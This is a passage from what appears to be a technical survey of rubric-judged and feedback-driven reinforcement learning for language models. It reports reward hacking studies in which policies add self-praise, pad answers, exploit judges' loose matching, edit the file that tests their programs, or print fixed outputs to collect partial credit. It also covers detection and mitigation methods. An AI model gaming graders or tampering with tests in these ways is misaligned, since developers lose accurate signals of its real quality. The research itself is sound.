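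HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded on 1,000 conversations, followed the same pattern. Training with the weak judge raised the score from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, but it then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, although the loss is 19% by their own figures. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training too long with the weak judge lost some of the gain, but the policy still ended well above its starting point.

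The panel also makes mistakes. On about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from experts in each field, the panel models scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight (100 is perfect). The strong training judge scored 80, as high as the panel, so some of its 15% to 28% may be disagreement between equally good graders. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This gap of four to six points on ordinary answers grew very large in training, probably because training steers the policy toward answers the judge gets wrong.

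### How judges give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 wrong credits and then sorted the explanations. Three kinds of error accounted for nearly equal shares. The examples here apply them to the question about a child's fever:

- Partly met criteria (36%): the criterion asks for the dose and how often to repeat it, and the judge accepts the dose alone.
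- Unstated content (35%): the answer says to watch the child closely, and the judge takes this to include when to see a doctor.
- Loose matching (29%): the criterion asks for a warning against aspirin, and the judge accepts a general remark about being careful with medicines.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same. Those proportions also hardly changed during training or between fields. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent some of the errors in the largest group, though the study didn't try this.

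Policies also learn cruder tricks, such as adding claims that their answers are correct, which earned credit in *OPD Before RL* (2026). When the researchers told the judge not to reward such claims and to quote supporting text, the average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one late checkpoint, all eight answers earned full credit in 41% of groups, so the rubric no longer gave a gradient for those groups.

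### What a stronger judge doesn't cure

To look for gaps in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the base model's. They used the medical run with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the base model on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

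| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of "avoids" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

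However, the judges in the comparison without the rubric had instructions that put long answers at a disadvantage. They had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and rank a short accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. Their rating for factual correctness also depended on the number of errors rather than the proportion of claims that were false. When the policy met more "contains" criteria on a given prompt, it tended to make more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of its claims that were false didn't rise (−0.01). So the trained model may have made more errors mainly because it said more, rather than because it knew less medicine. The extra errors are still bad for a patient who acts on the answer.

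On HealthBench conversations, where answers grew less, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Across all four runs, a stronger training judge also reduced the drop in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons when the judges had no rubric. Each configuration was trained only once, and nobody retrained with a more balanced rubric, so the evidence for the explanation is only correlational.

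### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary run, nobody knows the true quality of an answer or all of the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias that they control. They start from a simple model:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Hacking occurs when the average bias in the scores goes up while true quality stalls or falls. To make this visible, they added 0.5 to the score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, and recorded the score without the bonus separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four such features on two datasets. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

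| Training data | Feature that earned the bonus | Step when hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | A particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

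An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. On each dataset, the policy exploited features sooner when they were more strongly associated with good answers, presumably because training reinforced the features and answer quality together. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the bonus for it first had to make up for a lower score on everything else. If this pattern holds beyond these six runs, the biases that policies exploit first are also the hardest to distinguish from quality.

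Self-praise hurt performance most once the policy discovered it. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, and fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

The bonus was large, given that the researchers counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.5 without the bonus. Natural biases are probably smaller and slower to take over. The score without the bonus also came from an ordinary judge with its own biases, so the experiment measures only the planted bias.

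### Dropping criteria at random

A model gains the most from a shortcut when the same criterion rewards it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at each step. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same subset, so GRPO can still compare them, and the method needs no extra judge calls.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood in for true quality. Sonnet graded answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, and ResearchQA, a set of research questions, using those benchmarks' own criteria. The results for an 8-billion-parameter model were:

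| Benchmark and training rubric | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Late in training, dropout raised scores by about 2 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other, but scores still fell a long way after their peak. On ResearchQA, the best checkpoint from the run without dropout scored ten points higher than the dropout run's later average, so dropout is most useful when developers can't tell when to stop training.

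Nearly all of these comparisons rest on single runs. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, for which the researchers ran dropout twice. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only one showed a gain, of three points. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance.

Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed also did worse, by 1.2 points, even though those criteria give GRPO its gradient. The researchers suspect that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

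Rubrics often contain several criteria for the same requirement, which makes dropping each criterion independently less effective. If three criteria express one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Block Dropout drops the three together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It beat independent dropping by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain came from a comparison with the weaker of two repeated runs. Averaging both runs of each method reduces that gain to less than a point.

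Sonnet also graded against written criteria, so none of this shows whether dropout protects qualities that no rubric mentions.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, go after missing and vague criteria directly. Their method, RubricArmor, attacks each rubric before the policy can:

1. A language model writes an answer that is meant to pass every criterion and still fail the task.
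2. If the answer does pass, a quality judge that hasn't seen the rubric checks that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria have survived.

This process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

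The researchers first tested whether the rubrics could pick the better of two answers, using existing labels from nine test sets. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain didn't come from adding lots of criteria.

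The researchers then trained three small policies on each kind of rubric. GPT-4.1-mini served as the judge during training, and GPT-4.1 judged true quality. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. On HealthBench-Hard, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 28.9 to 32.2, while the best alternative raised it to 30.8.

These results show that better rubrics train better models, but they are weaker evidence about reward hacking. Nobody tracked whether the training score and the outside score diverged, and the two judges come from the same family, so they may miss the same flaws. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also call this evidence indirect.

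### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running a panel of leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers per prompt, and then measure how likely the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

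If the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. The gap closes as the policy learns to write the kind of answer it would write if it could see the rubric, but without seeing it. Answers written with the rubric in view scored far above the policy's ordinary answers throughout training, so they made a steady target.

In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no signal to stop early. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the judge's peak.

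The panel that defined true quality here used the same rubric, which limits what the signal can detect. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the base model when it judged without the rubric, but the signal would have given no warning because the gap kept closing until the end.

Wang, Hao and colleagues instead used an agent to read the training logs. It is given the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, and compares early answers with late ones to find habits that have spread. In five of the six runs with a planted bias, its best version placed the start of hacking within 16 steps of the reference point. In the sixth, where the format habit spread gradually, it was 82 steps late. All six runs contained hacking, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

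### Exploits of binary and graded rewards

Policies exploit binary verifiers too. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles and let them edit the file that tested their programs. With only a verifiable reward, the policy stopped solving the puzzles and changed the tests instead. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) planted realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and calls to software tools, and found that simple optimizers exploited them to get high scores for wrong answers. Such faults aren't rare. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, cite Rajan's finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, accept an incorrect fix.

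Arunkumar and colleagues also compared several faulty rewards on one task. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that determined the decision. The program has only 124,416 possible situations, so the researchers could compute the true quality of every explanation. The model's true quality score was 0.731 before training, and training on that score raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

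One graded reward checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize extra ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Its reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. In all ten replications, true quality also ended lower than in matching runs trained on the exact score, though by varying amounts.

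A binary reward checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Almost every rollout passed from the start, so 137 of 150 steps gave no signal. Because the model learned almost nothing, the binary reward did less harm, and true quality ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting value.

Other imperfect graded rewards did no damage. Training with a language-model judge, or with a checker that couldn't tell some related features apart, produced a policy about as good as training on the true score did. Both graders made mistakes but mostly scored better explanations above worse ones. The harmful rewards gave too much credit for something the policy could easily do more of.

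Even a small reward for partial success can lead a model to exploit the grader. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a model to write programs and added a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. The model began to submit "drafts" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed value such as 0, and it ended up solving fewer problems than with all-or-nothing scoring. A weak policy can get more reward this way than by trying to solve the problem. If 40% of its honest attempts crash, printing 0 earns more on average until over 10% of all its honest attempts are correct.

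Rounding a reward model's continuous score to discrete levels can also help. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trained a model for empathetic conversation, found that this gave better results and delayed hacking. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) chose a binary reward for factual accuracy, arguing that it gives a cleaner signal than a continuous one.

In these direct comparisons, policies gamed graded rewards more than binary ones. A binary verifier gives no reward for a partial exploit, while a graded one can reward each step toward a full exploit. But most of the comparisons used graded rewards with an obvious weakness, and the graded rewards that did no harm in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment show that the weakness matters more than the number of reward levels.

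Before training, a developer can check whether a reward encourages padding by using it to score sample answers of known quality. In Arunkumar and colleagues' test, the reward that encouraged padding ranked the worse of two explanations first 21% of the time. The binary reward's error rate was 50%, the same as chance, because it gave most pairs the same score. Judged on ranking errors alone, the reward that encouraged padding would have looked better, even though it did more harm. The warning sign was that it scored padded explanations above their true quality.

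## Written feedback as a training signal

A rubric score of 0.66 doesn't identify which criterion the policy's response missed, even if the judge wrote down the reason. If a program divides by zero on line 73, the error message gives the fault, the line and the input that caused it, but a binary reward is just 0. Similarly, a score of 4 out of 10 for a research proposal leaves out the reviewer's comment that it lacks a control group.

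Written feedback can carry far more information than the one bit in a binary reward, but training needs numbers that show which tokens to make more likely. One way to get these numbers is to give the model the feedback and measure how its predictions change.

### How SDPO works

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). One round goes like this:

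1. The policy writes several rollouts for a prompt, as in GRPO.
2. The environment runs each one and returns text, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. The training program builds a longer prompt for each failed rollout. It contains the question and a successful rollout from the same group or, if there is none, the feedback.
4. The same model reads the longer prompt followed by its original attempt. It writes nothing new, but at every position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens.
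5. An update moves the policy's probabilities without the feedback toward the ones it assigned with the feedback in view.

In this arrangement the model with the feedback is the teacher and the model without it is the student. The loss is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( πθ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ stopgrad[ πθ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ] )

Here x is the question, f is the feedback, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the attempt before token t. The KL divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. "Stopgrad" holds the teacher's side fixed during the update. Otherwise, the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

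Suppose the task is to write a function that averages a list, and the policy writes a single line that returns the sum divided by the length. A test with an empty list produces "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". With that message in view, the model might change its prediction for the first word of the function's body:

| Next token | Probability without the message | Probability with it | Log of the ratio |
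|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| if | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.95 |

The log of the ratio serves as the advantage. The update makes "return" less likely at this point and "if" more likely, so the policy starts to check for an empty list first. The two predictions would be almost the same at the function's name, so the update changes little there. GRPO would update on this program only if another program in the group had passed, and it would then make all of this program's tokens less likely, including those in the correct formula.

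The extra pass over the attempt takes little time compared with generating it, but the teacher needs to change slowly. When it changed as fast as the student, the best accuracy on a programming test was 36.1%, compared with 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start and about 50% with one that changed gradually.

### How it compares with GRPO

Hübotter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. SDPO raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts.

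Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that both methods were trained and tested on the same 131 problems. Training used only half of the tests for each problem. The comparison with GRPO is still fair, but it measures how quickly a model learns a small set of problems, not how well it solves new ones.

Shorter runs show which text helped:

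| Text in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A successful rollout | 42.6% |
| Both kinds | 48.3% |
| Both kinds and the original attempt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did not raise the score above GRPO's final score, so much of SDPO's advantage depends on combining them with the policy's own successes. Repeating the original attempt in the prompt biased the teacher towards it and reduced exploration. When the researchers averaged SDPO's token scores into one number per rollout, the method still beat GRPO, but by less than full SDPO did, so both the text and the token-level credit contributed.

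SDPO can also run when the environment returns only a score, by using successful rollouts as feedback for failed ones. On four science subjects and a test of tool use, two models averaged 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. Nearly two-thirds of that lead comes from one model's result in chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO did better in biology with both models. This version of SDPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group fails, because there is no successful rollout to give the teacher.

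### Hard questions with a binary reward

Written feedback should matter most before the first success, when a binary reward gives no gradient. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine programming questions that the base model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. They trained a separate copy of the model on each question, updating it after every 16 attempts, and recorded when it first found a solution.

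SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as ordinary repeated sampling to reach a 22% chance of finding a solution. After 2,750 attempts, it had succeeded in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation in which the model kept seeing its earlier feedback. On an easier set of 19 questions, repeated sampling needed about 2.4 times as many attempts as SDPO. The researchers kept only questions that at least one method solved, so these success rates would be lower on hard questions in general.

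At the start, the teacher couldn't solve most of these questions either, with zero accuracy on 78% of them even after seeing one round of feedback. The updates must therefore have helped by removing particular mistakes one at a time until a full solution became likely enough to sample. SDPO solved one question that neither of the other two methods solved, first succeeding after 321 attempts.

### Training on the corrected attempt

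Unlike SDPO, the method in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the teacher attempt a better answer. The policy writes a first attempt, reads a critique from another model and writes a second attempt. Training then makes the policy more likely to give the second attempt in response to the original question alone, so that it needs no critique when people use it.

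The reward for the second attempt sets the strength and direction of the update:

advantage = reward of the second attempt − mean reward of the first attempts

Suppose four first attempts all fail and the critiques lead to four correct revisions. Comparing the revisions with the first attempts gives each revision an advantage of 1, whereas comparing them with one another would give no gradient because they all score 1. The method can therefore train on a group of failed first attempts that would give GRPO no gradient, as long as some revisions succeed.

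A second method trains the policy to predict the critique of its own attempt, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with critiques from a 235-billion-parameter one. These are its scores on first attempts, without a critique:

| Test | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with critiques and revisions | Training on the revision | Predicting the critique |
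|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (trained on DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Adding the critiques to GRPO hardly changed the policy's first attempts on most of these tests, because it mainly taught the policy to revise. Training on the revision worked less well when each critique was replaced with a sentence that only stated whether the answer was correct.

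The gains were very large on puzzles and small in mathematics, where the test problems were less like the training problems. Some of the benefit may also have come from the critic's greater ability, because a critique from a model 29 times as large can contain part of the solution. The GRPO run without critiques did not include that information.

### Letting a diagnosis set the weight of each token

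Feedback can also adjust GRPO's updates without replacing its reward. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on interactive web applications, where many different programs can satisfy the same request. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the code and grades it against a rubric. Code that won't load scores 0, code that would fail when run scores 0.1, and working code scores between 0.2 and 1.

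The judge also quotes the lines it identifies as the cause of each fault. A program finds those lines in the rollout and traces related code, such as functions that use the same variable. If the application's advantage is negative, tokens in the quoted lines get three times the usual weight and tokens in related code get 1.5 times. For example, if an application has an advantage of −0.8 and a broken reset button, tokens in the button's code get −2.4, those in related code get −1.2 and the rest get −0.8. Grad2Reward also divides a judge's verdict among tokens, but it uses the judge's internal gradients instead of a written diagnosis.

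If the advantage is positive, the faulty lines keep a weight of 1 and everything outside the diagnosed regions gets 1.2. This means that a bug in a better-than-average application still becomes more likely, only by less than the code around it. Penalizing the bug directly might seem better, but it gave worse results:

| Training | Pass rate on MiniAppBench |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, the starting point | 26.85% |
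| Binary reward for meeting every criterion | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, faults always penalized | 37.00% |
| Graded reward, weights that follow the advantage | 41.25% |

The diagnosis improved on the graded reward by 8.25 points, a larger gain than the graded reward had made over the binary one. However, the weights also make updates from poor applications stronger relative to those from good ones. A run with the same weights on randomly chosen lines would show how much of the gain came from finding the right code.

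The weights multiply an existing advantage, so they give no signal when every application in a group has the same score. The judge never runs the code, and Jin and colleagues treat its findings as likely rather than proven causes of a fault.

### When the model can't use the feedback

SDPO depends on the model's ability to understand what it reads. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Mixing GRPO's advantage estimates into SDPO helped the weakest Qwen3 model but made stronger ones perform slightly worse.

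Even a model that understands the text may fail to connect it to the mistake. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) collected wrong solutions in which other models had marked the faulty sentences. They measured how much the teacher's predictions shifted just after the first error, compared with sentences before it. They scored this shift in units of the usual variation within the same solution, with 0 meaning no special reaction to the error.

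When the three models could see a correct reference solution, the scores ranged from −0.17 to 0.21 across three sets of problems. With a critique by GPT-5.2, the scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.20. GPT-5.2 had seen the same reference solution, so its critique added no outside facts about the answer. The researchers attribute the difference to the search through the reasoning that finding an error requires, which a model does when it writes a critique but not when it only assigns probabilities to existing text.

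Quoting the faulty sentence in a critique changes the teacher's predictions at that sentence, and explaining the fault lowers the probability the teacher assigns to what the student wrote. With a larger teacher, a quote without an explanation sometimes made the faulty text more likely.

Reference solutions can still be useful in training. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with four to eight characters and tested it on puzzles with nine to eleven. The model scored 50.9% with GRPO, 56.7% with self-distillation from a reference solution, and 60.6% when critiques were added to self-distillation. Feedback that doesn't identify the model's errors can evidently teach something else, perhaps a general approach to the puzzles. That may also be why SDPO works with successful rollouts as its only feedback.

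Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) train the teacher as well as the student in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*. The teacher is given the feedback and learns to make successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely, and the student then learns from the improved teacher. This method beat both GRPO and ordinary self-distillation on science and programming. Plain reinforcement learning on the sparse reward remained the best method both in mathematics and when training began from a base model with no prior instruction training.

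### When the feedback is wrong

Critic models often misreport errors, whereas compilers rarely do. In Maniparambil and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 quoted a passage near a real error in 57% to 67% of wrong solutions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model criticizing its own work did so in only 18% to 21%, even when given the reference solution. In one case, it listed five "errors" but described each as correct.

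Weak critiques can still help. In the puzzle experiment, replacing the stronger critic with the policy itself lowered the final score only from 60.6% to 59.3%. But every critic in these experiments had access to a correct solution, so the result doesn't show that a model can correct itself without help.

The harm from a wrong critique depends on what else controls the update. SDPO's loss contains no reward, so misleading feedback that moves the teacher in the wrong direction moves the student too, a limitation Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge. Song and colleagues score each revision, so a critique that leads to a wrong answer produces no positive update. In Jin and colleagues' method, a mistaken diagnosis can emphasize the wrong lines but can't reverse the direction that the reward sets. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) filters a weaker model's critiques before a stronger model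 learns from them.

These safeguards depend on how accurate the reward is. If a judge supplies both the reward and the critique, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

### When the model learns to sound corrected

A student model trained to imitate a teacher that has seen the solution can learn to write as if it had seen the solution too, without learning what the teacher knows. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way began to refer to a "reference solution" that wasn't in their prompt. One model finished a calculation and then doubted it because "the reference solution says" otherwise. These references became more common throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

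Yang and colleagues trace this to information the student can't have. Suppose half the reference solutions for a kind of problem start with algebra and half with geometry. The teacher is given the solution, so it can predict the start, but the student can do no better than assign each a probability of one half. That leaves a loss of one bit at that choice, which the student can't remove by getting better at the problems. Individual updates still push the student toward whichever solution the teacher was given, and over time it starts to memorize links between questions and hidden solutions. Their remedy resembles Jin and colleagues'. The reward determines whether each token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher affects only the size of the change.

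Kim and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per answer when it worked alone, and about nine times when it could see a full solution. Training the model with SDPO on mathematics, with full solutions in the teacher's prompt, cut its score on the 2024 AIME by about 40%. Training it with GRPO raised the score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

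To test whether the loss of doubt was a cause, they penalized ten words that express doubt during ordinary GRPO training. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. They also trained the model to imitate 800 correct answers it had written. Its AIME score fell only from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written them without seeing the solution, but to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view.

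This seems to contradict SDPO's good results in science, where answers also became much shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry questions fall into six types, so a model can learn a short procedure for each and has little need to reconsider. In their tests, SDPO learned quickly from up to 128 mathematics problems but fell behind GRPO with 512, and it did worse on unfamiliar problems throughout. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, ranks information by how much it presupposes the solution. By that measure, an error message should be safer than a worked answer.

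Critiques have the opposite effect on style. On logic puzzles, Maniparambil and colleagues examined the places after an error where the teacher most strongly favored a different word from the student's. When the teacher was given a critique, the word it favored was one like "wait" or "but" in 23.9% of cases, compared with 4.9% when it was given a reference solution. The share also rose after correct sentences, from 4.9% to 7.7%, so a student could learn to interrupt sound reasoning.

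Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the content of a critique also matters. A 32-billion-parameter model resumed its own failed solutions to 19 problems that it had never solved in eight attempts. It succeeded 4.3% of the time with only the sentence "Wait, I should correct this reasoning" and 9.3% of the time with a critique added. The version with the critique also restarted at the faulty sentence instead of at a fixed point, so part of the gain may have come from cutting the solution in a better place.

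### Tasks with no verifier

Hübotter and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work, but Song and colleagues tested their methods on it. Language models scored the stories from 1 to 10:

| Test | Base model | GRPO | Training on the revision | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Training used story prompts from LitBench. WritingBench also covers other kinds of writing and uses GPT-4.1-mini as its judge. On that benchmark, training on revisions beat GRPO by 0.8 points instead of 2.0. The lead may be smaller because the skill transfers only partly to other kinds of writing, or because the policy learned some preferences of the judge it trained with. Human ratings would help distinguish these explanations.

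The web applications are an intermediate case, because a person can click a button to see whether it works but no single test covers the whole request. Jin and colleagues' model also improved from 71.71 to 76.19 on ArtifactsBench, which has different tasks and scoring rules. But its gains on MiniAppBench were uneven, and its pass rate on tools such as calculators and converters fell from 31.6% to 24.1%.

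In both studies a language model still judged which answers were better, so the weaknesses of rubric judges apply here too. Written feedback could make those weaknesses easier to exploit, because a critique can include details of the judge's preferences that a policy given only a score would have to discover by trial and error.
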